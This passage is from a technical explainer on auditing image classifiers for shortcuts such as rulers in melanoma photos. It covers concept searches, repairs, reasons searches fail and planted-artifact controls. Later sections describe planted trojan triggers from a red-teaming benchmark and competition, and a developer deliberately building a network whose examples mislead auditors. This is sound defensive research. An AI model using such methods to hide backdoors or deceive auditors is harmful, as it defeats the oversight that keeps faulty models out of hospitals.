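| Melanoma; source collection | ResNet | 25 | 11 |
| Melanoma; source collection | Transformer | 38 | 14 |

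Auditors need a reference model to interpret these gaps. In the tumour task, the ResNet's gap was 40 points, similar to its gap in the effusion task. But the reference model had a gap of 28 points in the tumour task, so much of the ResNet's gap there probably comes from pictures that are harder in some hospitals than in others, or from cues that balancing did not remove. Without a reference model, an auditor could blame the whole gap on a shortcut. Training a reference model requires enough pictures of the rare combinations, which developers often lack.

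Achara and colleagues also tried to find where in the picture the cue was. They trained a third model to recognise the cue itself, such as the patient's sex, and drew heatmaps for all three models. For each picture they divided the heatmaps into a grid and ranked the cells by attribution. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rankings for the audited, cue and reference models, the shortcut score for the picture is

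$$\rho = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}),$$

where $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that a straight-line fit on $w$ does not explain. A high score means that the audited model and the cue model attend to the same places, beyond what the reference model's heatmap would predict. Comparing the audited and reference models in the same way, with the cue model's ranking taken out, gives a map of the proper evidence.

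Averaging these maps over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in only some pictures, so the researchers sorted the pictures into eight overlapping groups by the pattern of their maps. In a hair-colour task, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures in one group. Most of the ten showed blond people and nearly all showed men, and blond men were rare in the training data. The researchers chose to show this group because it had many errors, but it illustrates how grouping can direct an auditor to the pictures worth inspecting. In the chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, which is consistent with the model using the patient's sex.

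To test the maps, Achara and colleagues hid an eighth of each picture. Hiding the cells with the proper evidence usually hurt performance most. In a task with waterbirds and landbirds, it reduced the ResNet's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points. Hiding the shortcut cells had smaller and less consistent effects. In the effusion task, it narrowed the transformer's gap between groups by 7 points, while hiding random cells widened the gap by 23. For the ResNet in the same task, hiding either shortcut cells or random cells narrowed the gap by 6 points. In the tumour task, hiding the shortcut cells widened the gap for both networks.

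The researchers call these masking tests "not conclusive" because blank cells make the pictures unfamiliar. The maps also count a cell towards the shortcut if both models attend to it less than expected, even though hiding such a cell may have no effect. The method needs a known cue with labels, so an auditor can use it to test a suspected shortcut but not to find a new one.

### Switching off components

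The auditor can change the model instead of the pictures, for example by setting a ruler neuron to zero and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, the model uses the neuron, but the neuron may also respond to something other than rulers. If they don't, other components may carry the same information, as probably happened in the aircraft model.

Dreyer and colleagues tried to repair their melanoma model by switching off, or pruning, the 40 neurons they had marked as spurious out of the layer's 512. As an alternative, they removed the training pictures that had artifacts and retrained the model, adding artifacts to random pictures during training so that the artifacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

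Pruning and retraining both slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures. But the pruned model was still highly sensitive to added rulers, plasters and red tints. The red tint cut its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to all three.

The likely reason is that the model had spread the shortcuts over many neurons. Suppose a ruler raises the melanoma score by 4 points. If the 40 marked neurons contribute 0.04 points each, they account for 1.6. The other 472 can supply the remaining 2.4 by contributing only about 0.005 each. None of them would stand out in a search or look like a ruler neuron in its example pictures, yet together they produce 60% of the effect. Some training methods encourage this kind of spread. VGG-13 networks developed more redundant components when trained with dropout, which switches off random components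 during training.

The red tint may exaggerate the problem. The red-skin neuron strongly supported "other", so real red skin should make the model less likely to predict melanoma. Yet the tint made it predict melanoma for lesions that were not melanoma. The model may have been reacting to the changed colour of the mole. If so, the test measured a weakness to odd colours as well as the shortcut the search had found.

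A search can therefore identify the right shortcut but find only a small part of the mechanism behind it. To measure how much of the effect the found components account for, an auditor can repeat the insertion test with them switched off. If the spurious score falls only from 0.15 to 0.12, the components account for about a fifth of the effect.

Achara and colleagues had more success turning down activity at certain positions than in certain neurons. They multiplied the activations at each position by a factor between 0 and 2, low where the shortcut map was strong and high where the map of proper evidence was strong. This narrowed the average gap between groups for every dataset and network. In the effusion task, the gap shrank by 12.8 points for the transformer but barely changed for the ResNet. Turning activity down according to a randomly shuffled map mostly did nothing or made results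 worse, so the positions evidently mattered. Turning down the shortcut regions without boosting the rest was unreliable in the tumour and skin tasks, where the cue was the source of the picture. The source can affect staining, colour and texture across the whole picture.

### Searching again after a repair

A repair can fail or simply move the shortcut to other components. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how this happens with a repair that removes a concept's direction from a layer. If $v$ is the artifact's CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the artifact, the repair replaces each picture's activations $h$ with

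$$h' = h - \big((h - z) \cdot v\big)\, v.$$

Every picture then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use that direction to detect the artifact. But if the developers go on to train the earlier layers, the network may learn to represent the artifact in another direction. Suppose a ruler used to raise neuron 1, so that $v = (1, 0)$, and after further training it raises neuron 2 instead. The repair no longer removes the ruler signal, and an auditor who checks with the old CAV won't detect it.

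The auditor should fit new CAVs and probes after any retraining and run the word search again, because neuron 403 may no longer respond to scale bars. Delzer and Bender advise fitting the CAV on pictures that all have the same diagnosis, so that it doesn't pick up the disease along with the artifact. The insertion test needs no refitting, which makes it the best way to compare the model before and after retraining.

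Achara and colleagues recalculated their maps after each intervention and used the new maps for the next one. After five rounds, the transformer's gap in the effusion task had narrowed from about 37 points to 17, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it was still wider than the reference model's 10. In the skin task, the average shortcut score was 0.079 in the first round and 0.078 in the fifth, so the later rounds barely changed what the maps measured.

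Repairs also depend on the search that comes before them. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under deliberately hard conditions, with little data and a very strong link between the cue and the label. All but one required labels showing which pictures contained the cue. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and SpRAy, which groups pictures by their heatmaps, performed poorly with complex cues and very small groups. There were also too few pictures of the rare combinations of cue and label to choose reliably between repaired models. If the checking set has only five melanomas without a ruler, one picture changes the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points.

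Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the one method that does not need such labels, was the most consistent in the comparison. It uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to flip the model's answer, and a person then judges whether the true label has changed too. In one example, a model meant to recognise smiles switched its answer to "smiling" when the generator made a watermark bolder and left the mouth alone. The person rejects such a change, and the altered picture goes into the next round of training with its original label. Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by another team would be welcome.

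These edits can also test whether the model relies on an artifact, even if the auditor hasn't named the artifact beforehand. As the model improves, the person should agree that the label has changed in a larger share of the edits. However, the generator has to be good enough to make visible, realistic changes, because it can also flip the model's answer with faint noise that means nothing to a person.

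A repaired model may also have learned to ignore pasted artifacts while still relying on real ones, much as the building-damage model trained on pasted buildings did well mainly on pasted ones. Dreyer and colleagues reduced this risk by retraining with handmade artifacts and testing with rulers and plasters taken from real pictures, although they still had to blend those into clean pictures. Developers can go further by excluding some photographs with real artifacts, and some ruler designs, from the repair so that the auditor can test the model on them afterwards.

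## Why a search can miss a shortcut

A concept search can find nothing even when the model relies on an artifact on the query list. This can happen for at least six reasons, which need different fixes, so it is worth finding out which ones apply before trusting an empty result.

### Too few pictures with the artifact

The auditing dataset has to contain the artifact, because without pictures of rulers even a ruler neuron's strongest examples will show something else.

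Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that a neuron's label can depend on the pictures used to choose it. They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. Sixty neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The two collections differ in what they contain, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

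CAVs were just as unstable. For 32 concepts, the CAVs from the two collections had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Yet most of these CAVs were good at detecting their concept in their own collection.

The simplest check is to count the pictures that contain the artifact. The melanoma audit by Dreyer and colleagues probably included only about 18 pictures with plasters, yet it found a plaster neuron. If an artifact were ten times rarer, at most about two of a neuron's 20 example pictures could show it.

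Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend running the audit on pictures that resemble the training data. An artifact that is rare in the training data would be just as rare in those pictures, so the auditor should also add pictures that contain it. This works only for artifacts that somebody has thought of. For other artifacts, the auditor can at least run the search on a second dataset and look more closely at the components whose labels change.

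### A semantic model that does not recognise the artifact

The search can also fail because the semantic model doesn't recognise the artifact, as may happen with chest drains on X-rays.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with artifacts. In user studies with everyday pictures, Dreyer and colleagues compared semantic models' similarity scores with people's judgments. Agreement varied between models and was highest for newer and better versions of CLIP.

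An auditor can check this with the same kind of comparison as for gaps in satellite images, using about 50 pictures with the artifact and 50 similar ones without it, all cropped as the search would crop them. If closeness to the phrase distinguishes the two sets little better than chance (an AUC near 0.5), an empty result for that phrase is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use the artifact.

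Besides trying synonyms or a semantic model trained for the field, the auditor can search with an image, which SemanticLens also accepts. This helps when the semantic model represents the artifact but no caption in its training data named it. If the model doesn't represent the artifact, the auditor has to use a probe or CAV instead.

### Components that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a component polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks learn more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

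This is a problem for a search that averages a component's examples. Suppose a semantic model represents rulers and hairs by two lists of numbers at right angles. If half of a neuron's examples show rulers and half show hairs, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. If only two of 20 examples show rulers, the similarity to "ruler" is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.9^2}} \approx 0.11.$$

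Real lists are rarely at right angles, so the drop is usually smaller. But matches in CLIP's space often depend on differences of a few hundredths, so even a small drop can cause a search to miss a neuron.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found such neurons in ResNets trained on ImageNet. One responded to shaggy dogs and mazes, and another to lipstick and wild boar. To find them, the researchers split each neuron's 100 strongest examples into two clusters in CLIP's space and checked whether the clusters were far apart. SemanticLens has a similar measure. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the lists in the two clusters, it calculates

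$$\text{polysemanticity}_k = 1 - \cos(s_1, s_2).$$

A high value tells the auditor to search the two clusters separately.

PURE can also split the neuron itself. For each example, it calculates how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation. It then clusters the examples by these contributions and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. The clusters were more distinct than those from an earlier method based on activations, but the researchers judged this with CLIP and had no human ratings. The user also has to choose the number of clusters in advance. A role that appears in only two of 100 examples is unlikely to get its own cluster.

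Sparse autoencoders are another common remedy, though their rare features can be unreliable. Some mixtures may be hard for any method to separate. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a melanoma model that represents colour patterns in moles together with natural variation in skin tone.

### Artifacts spread over many components

An artifact's signal can be spread across so many neurons that no single one stands out. This may have happened in the pruned melanoma model, although the search could also have missed a few neurons that respond strongly to rulers.

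Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a ruler in an image raises the activation of 400 neurons, each by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any one of these neurons would detect rulers with an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than chance, and the images that activate it most would rarely show a ruler. If the neurons vary independently, their sum would have an AUC of about 0.92. The next layer computes weighted sums of neurons, so it can use this signal, but a search that examines neurons one at a time would miss it.

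A good sign of this problem is a probe that easily detects the artifact in a layer where no single component matches it. Switching components off is less informative because others may carry the same information or take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on language models, in which removing one component activated later ones that were normally inactive.

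The remedy is to search for directions instead of neurons. A CAV adds up small contributions from the whole layer, but the auditor needs example pictures to fit one. Some methods, such as principal component analysis, find directions without labelled examples. Pahde and colleagues point out that none of these directions is guaranteed to represent the artifact, and a person still has to inspect them.

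### Cues with no clear location

Blur, scanner noise and file compression affect the whole picture. If a component responds to one of them, its example images look like ordinary lungs or moles, and cropping them doesn't reveal the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues found that the explanation methods they tested were especially ineffective at detecting unknown artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

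Vision networks easily pick up traces of image processing that people often can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 networks by training linear classifiers on their outputs. With the best networks, the classifiers were over 80% accurate at identifying the level of JPEG compression (from six options), sharpening (from three) or resizing (from three).

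The researchers also looked for traces of the camera. They hid the central 95% of each photograph so that the subject couldn't reveal the camera. Using what was left, a classifier could identify the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type network, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

These traces can change predictions. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the most similar training pictures. Accuracy could rise if the training pictures with the right label had been processed the same way as the test picture, and fall if those with wrong labels had been. They set up these matches for every test picture, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary data.

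The traces were generally strongest in CLIP-type networks, the same kind that auditors use as semantic models. A text query probably still won't find them, because captions rarely mention compression. CLIP might also rate two components as similar partly because their examples came from the same kind of camera.

The auditor can use the image records to check for shortcuts involving scanners and hospitals. Compression, blur and sharpness are easier to check, because the auditor can alter them in clean pictures and see whether the predictions change.

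### What the strongest examples leave out

Most searches look only at the few pictures that activate a component most. Oikarinen and Weng checked their component labels against a wider range. The labels usually fitted the top 0.1% of pictures well, but pictures from the top 1% and 5% often showed different things, partly because the dataset had few pictures of each complex concept.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. One neuron in a ResNet-18 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. When the researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had found 31%.

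They warn that these judgments are subjective. The figure may also overstate the problem, because 93% of the lowest ranges had labels like "black or blue or grey", which the method also gives to untrained networks. Such activations probably don't represent any particular concept.

A neuron's lower activations also affect the model's output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that hiding what caused the highest activations changed predictions about as much as hiding what caused lower ones. So a neuron that activates most strongly on striped fabric could still help a model use rulers as a shortcut.

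To check for this, an auditor can look at random pictures from several activation ranges, starting with the components that matter most to the diagnosis. The search can also treat each range as a separate component, but using five ranges produces five times as many scores to check and more accidental matches.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) explains that a developer could also deliberately build a network whose strongest examples don't show what a component usually responds to. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should rely more on insertion tests, which don't use these examples.

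### When the automatic label is wrong

Some audits have a language model describe every component, then look for artifacts among the descriptions. This can fail because the pictures that activate a component most strongly often share several attributes, and the description may name the wrong ones. If most plasters in the dataset lie beside harmless moles on pale skin, a neuron that detects plasters might be described as "harmless mole on pale skin", and nobody would investigate it.

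*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such descriptions are. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, described SAE features from example pictures, then used only each description to predict which new pictures would activate the feature. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed pictures and false matches. Guessing scores about 50% in this test.

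With the most strongly activating pictures as examples, the average F1 was about 64% for computer-generated faces, 64% for tissue samples and 65% for satellite images. Using random pictures from a moderately high activation range raised the average for the two sets of real images, to about 70% for tissue and 71% for satellite images. The most strongly activating pictures are often unusual. For example, a feature for weakly stained tissue may respond most to an empty slide.

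These scores don't mean that a third of the descriptions were wrong, because many of the SAE features may have no short, accurate name. GPT-4.1 can describe a clear concept well. When the researchers used directions for known facial attributes, its descriptions scored 85% and the correct names scored 88%. GPT-4.1 also judged its own descriptions, so some errors on tissue samples may come from the judging. Newer models may be better at both describing and judging.

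The researchers also tried generating pairs of pictures that differed only in the feature. Using these pairs instead of random pictures as the contrast raised F1 from 65.9% to 67.2% for faces but lowered it from 68.4% to 60.5% for tissue. Removing glasses from a face is easy, but it is unclear what a tissue sample without "dense cellular architecture" should look like. The method might work for rulers and plasters, which are more like glasses.

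A common way to check a label is to ask people whether it fits the component's strongest examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why this isn't enough. Suppose a neuron is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active pictures, so the check doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, "skin photograph" would fit every example of a ruler neuron.

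One study tested 18 scoring methods by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including F1 and the overlap score from Network Dissection. An auditor should therefore also look at pictures that fit the label but don't activate the component.

Descriptions of neurons in language models have similar problems. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that in an early test on GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting the neurons' activations.

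### How architecture changes the odds

Dreyer and colleagues compared the second-to-last layers of several networks trained on ImageNet. The components of vision transformers were less clear than those of ResNets. ResNet-18, which has few neurons per layer, had more polysemantic neurons, probably because more concepts had to share each one. Larger networks such as ResNet-101 had more components with similar meanings, so stopping a search at the first match is riskier in those networks.

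The researchers suggest that ResNets are clearer because they replace negative activations with zero, which ties a high activation to a specific pattern. Transformers often don't do this. The measurement could also explain part of the difference, because the method for cropping examples didn't work on transformers and the researchers had to use a rougher substitute.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) gives another reason for caution. In an earlier study, people looked at pictures that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People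 still scored 60.0% for the ResNet and 53.6% for the transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, people did slightly better on the transformer, with a gain of 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet.

They then compared SAE features from six vision transformers. Some participants studied example images of a feature and clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

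| Model | Training | Location score (50 = chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

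ViT-B did better than the four general-purpose models, which are of similar size, so the type of training evidently matters a lot within this group of transformers. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so an auditor's confidence in a description is weak evidence that the description is right.

Models whose features responded to small, compact areas tended to score higher. Performance on other tasks didn't predict the scores. Developers can also make a model easier to search. When Dreyer and colleagues added a training penalty that kept most neurons inactive, the model's components became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant.

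### Planting an artifact as a control

An auditor can test the whole search at once by planting an artifact in a copy of the model and checking whether the search finds it. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods in a similar way, with models that they had confirmed to rely on planted artifacts. For an audit, the steps are:

1. Choose an artifact like the ones the audit is meant to rule out, and add it to many of the training pictures with one label.
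2. Train one copy of the model on these pictures and another on the originals, with the same settings.
3. Use an insertion test to confirm that the first copy relies on the artifact and the second doesn't.
4. Run the search on both copies with the query list, semantic model and thresholds from the real audit. Add the artifact to some auditing pictures, equally often for each label and about as often as real artifacts appear in the audit.

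The second copy, which lacks the shortcut, helps catch false alarms. If the search reports a ruler shortcut in both copies, it may only be detecting a general response to rulers that the network learned from everyday photographs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) likewise evaluates explanation methods by comparing models with and without a shortcut.

If the search misses the planted artifact, the auditor can find out why by first using a probe to check whether the layer carries the artifact. If it does, the auditor can then check whether the semantic model can tell pictures with the artifact from pictures without it. If it can, the likely causes are polysemantic neurons, a signal spread across neurons or a response below the top activations. The auditor can change the search to address the cause and run it again, preferably with a new artifact so that the search isn't tuned to the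 first one.

The planted artifact shouldn't be too easy to find. A search that finds a large black square on every melanoma picture may still miss a faint scale bar on a tenth of them. It helps to plant several artifacts of different strengths, including a diffuse one such as slight blur. Someone other than the person running the search should choose them, because a person who knows a ruler was planted is more likely to see one in a vague group of examples.

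The control requires the training data and enough computing power to train at least two more models. An auditor who has only the finished model could train a copy of it further on pictures with the artifact. This takes less computing power, but the copy may store a shortcut added late differently from one learned from the start. Even a successful control provides little evidence about kinds of artifact that nobody planted.

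## How often planted artifacts are found, and what a clean result is worth

Several research teams have planted artifacts in models to measure how often a method, or a person using it, finds the resulting shortcut.

### The tag, the stripe and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of test on TCAV. They trained networks on three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. To make a faulty model, they added an artifact to the training pictures that had one particular label. The artifact was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not yet reached puberty.

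Insertion tests confirmed that the faulty models had spurious scores above 0.85 and the normal ones below 0.1. The results therefore concern very strong shortcuts, which should be the easiest to find.

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues made CAVs for the artifacts and for six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge a child's age. They trained each CAV 100 times and used a statistical test to compare the scores.

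| What TCAV tested | Tag | Stripe | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artifact itself | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Only the parts of the hand | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The second row represents an auditor who doesn't think of the artifact. The scores for the parts of the hand did not differ significantly between the faulty and normal models, so they would not have looked suspicious. A real auditor would also have no normal copy of the model to compare with. TCAV did better at avoiding false alarms, as it did not report the artifacts in normal models.

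ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

### Whether people reject the faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations.

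| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. Among TCAV users, it lowered the median rating by one point for both the faulty model and the normal model, so the gap between them stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Professional auditors might do better, since only about half of the participants had ever trained a model and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

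These results are from 2022 and cover methods that were already a few years old. Newer searches make it much easier to test many concepts, which should help auditors find artifacts they would not have thought to photograph.

### Tests of newer word searches

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replaced the example pictures in TCAV with text. They trained a linear conversion $h$ from the space of a semantic model to the activations of the audited model. For a phrase $c$, the concept's direction is

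$$v_c = h(T(c)),$$

where $T(c)$ is the semantic model's list of numbers for the phrase. The auditor then measures how fast a class's score rises in that direction, as in ordinary TCAV. Once $h$ is ready, testing another phrase takes almost no work.

They tested this on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. To plant a shortcut, they removed every training patient who had atelectasis (a collapse of part of the lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They trained one network on the remaining data and another on the full set, then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their effect on the atelectasis score.

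In the biased network, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of 50 in the standard network. Only 4% of the biased network's top 50 related to atelectasis, compared with 56% of the standard network's. The biased network's AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test data with the same bias but 0.68 on ordinary test data, which suggests that it relied on the devices.

An auditor would probably notice 44 sentences about devices even without a second network for comparison. A result of 13 would be much harder to judge, because the standard network may use devices a little, since patients with a collapsed lung often have them, or the method may be noisy. Taking sentences from reports is a good way to lengthen a query list, but it leaves out things radiologists rarely write about, such as hospital tags.

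In the test with the planted microscope artifact, Rane and colleagues found only small, inconsistent differences between the faulty model and the clean one when they used three concept methods other than ICON.

TextCAVs also did well in a contest to identify secret trojans, which are planted rules that make a model give a chosen wrong label when a trigger appears. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with four of them. One made the network more likely to answer "coho salmon" when the picture contained a chair. Five teams tried to name the four triggers. TextCAVs and one other method named all four, two methods named three, and the fifth named only one, a spoon.

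The secret triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of pictures, so they were far weaker than the shortcuts in the 2022 study, and finding all four is more impressive. But a method that misses half of such triggers would still find all four about once in 16 tries. The contestants also knew that the network had trojans. The automated version of TextCAVs looked for concepts that affected this network but not a clean ImageNet network, and a hospital auditing a single model usually has no clean version of it.

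### Planted triggers that people could not find

The competition grew out of a larger benchmark with 12 trojans, which Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Four of the triggers were small patches such as a smiley face, four were ordinary objects such as a fork, and four were styles that changed the look of the whole picture, for example to resemble wood grain. The researchers tested nine methods that generate pictures of whatever the model responds to. They showed these pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options.

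On average, no single method led people to the right trigger more than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked in general for the style triggers. By the end of the 2024 competition, at least one method had succeeded on each patch and object trigger, but the style triggers were still hard to identify.

The strength of the triggers does not explain this, since the style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of pictures and the object triggers on only 31% to 43%. Together with TCAV's failure on the blur, this suggests that a cue affecting the whole picture can be very hard to find even if the model relies on it heavily.

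In the benchmark, generating pictures for each of the ten inner neurons that most raised the wrong label was less useful than generating them for the label itself. The researchers suspect that several neurons usually represent a trigger together, and that looking at many neurons brings up distracting features. They also warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

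### Tests of searches without a list

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of search, which looks for blind spots. A blind spot is a group of pictures that share a describable feature and on which a model does much worse. Shortcuts can cause blind spots. For example, a model that relies on rulers to detect melanoma may do much worse on melanomas photographed without them. The search methods group pictures that produce similar activations in a network, then look for groups with many errors.

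The researchers trained 100 networks to detect squares in simple drawings and planted one to three blind spots in each by mislabelling certain training pictures. They matched a returned group of pictures to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group belonged to it, and counted the blind spot as found if its matching groups together covered at least 80% of it. They repeated the test on everyday photographs with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

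| Method | Found in drawings | False groups in drawings | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method, the researchers' own, missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs. The false-group rates leave out every network in which a method found nothing, so they are less reassuring than they look. Nobody could calculate such a rate for the photographs, because those models probably had other blind spots that the researchers did not plant.

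All the methods found a smaller share of a model's blind spots when it had more of them, and most did worse on narrower ones, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras". A test with one planted artifact may therefore overestimate how well a method works on a model with several. These methods also need pictures on which the model fails. If every melanoma picture in the auditing dataset includes a ruler, a ruler shortcut may produce no errors to group.

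Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also start from errors but look for concepts. They break a layer's activations into a small set of concept directions. For each wrong prediction, they shift the activations slightly in the direction that would correct it and record which concepts appear or disappear. Suppose a model classifies a waterbird as a landbird because the bird is standing in a forest. The shift should remove the forest concept. A concept that the shift removes across many errors is suspect.

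The method recovered the background in a standard test with waterbirds and landbirds. The suspect concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the true background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On portraits, where the planted cue for blond hair was gender, the correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. But suppressing the suspect concepts still raised worst-group accuracy on the portraits by up to 10.4 percentage points, so they apparently affected the predictions despite matching gender poorly.

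There is less evidence on false alarms. In models trained on coloured digits without a shortcut, no concept scored above 0.7. But the method flags anything above 0.55, so it may still have flagged some concepts in these models.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tested a system that audits a classifier without looking inside it. A language model proposes a cue that the classifier may rely on, generates pictures with and without that cue, measures the classifier's scores and revises the proposal. The researchers built 130 test models by combining an object detector with a second detector for a cue, such as a beach behind a bird. The system's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier methods, though less well when the reliance on the cue was weak.

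Ten more models had two cues each. The system found both cues 80% of the time in the five models that needed both, but only 20% of the time in the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. An auditor who finds one shortcut, such as a ruler, should therefore keep looking for others. The system also did worse when a cue contradicted common associations, as in an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron. It used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is well behind current language models, so it would probably do better with a newer one.

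*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that such systems can also look better than they are, for example by recalling published analyses. This may have happened with the chest drains in the Goodfire experiment. Planting unfamiliar artifacts makes the test fairer.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search of a vision transformer that linked "freight car" to graffiti and "hummingbird" to bird feeders. Both links match earlier findings, which is encouraging, but they are only examples and don't give a detection rate.

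### The missing figure for SemanticLens

Nobody seems to have published a miss rate for searches like SemanticLens, which match single components with words. Dreyer and colleagues did not plant a set of artifacts in their melanoma model and count how many the search missed. The TextCAVs results are the closest substitute, but they may be too favourable because TextCAVs searches directions instead of neurons.

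Sparse autoencoders similarly lack tests with known answers on complex images, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often return nothing on data unlike their training data. An empty result may therefore reflect the autoencoder's limits more than the absence of a shortcut in the model.

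### What a pass means

Without a measured miss rate, an auditor can still calculate how much a clean result would be worth under different assumptions. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of models have a shortcut and that 60% of those shortcuts are on the query list. The search detects 80% of the listed shortcuts and raises a false alarm on 10% of models that have no shortcut.

Out of 1,000 models, 300 have a shortcut. The list covers 180 of these, and the search detects 144. The other 156 pass, along with 630 of the 700 sound models. So 786 models pass, and 156 of them, or about 20%, still have a shortcut. In general, the share is

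$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1 - \ell d)}{p(1 - \ell d) + (1 - p)(1 - a)},$$

where $p$ is the share of models with a shortcut, $\ell$ the share of shortcuts on the list, $d$ the detection rate for listed shortcuts and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The formula assumes one shortcut per faulty model and ignores the chance that a false alarm stops a faulty model for the wrong reason.

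The audit has lowered the risk from 30% to 20%, which is useful but may be less than a hospital would expect from a clean report. The share of shortcuts on the list makes a large difference:

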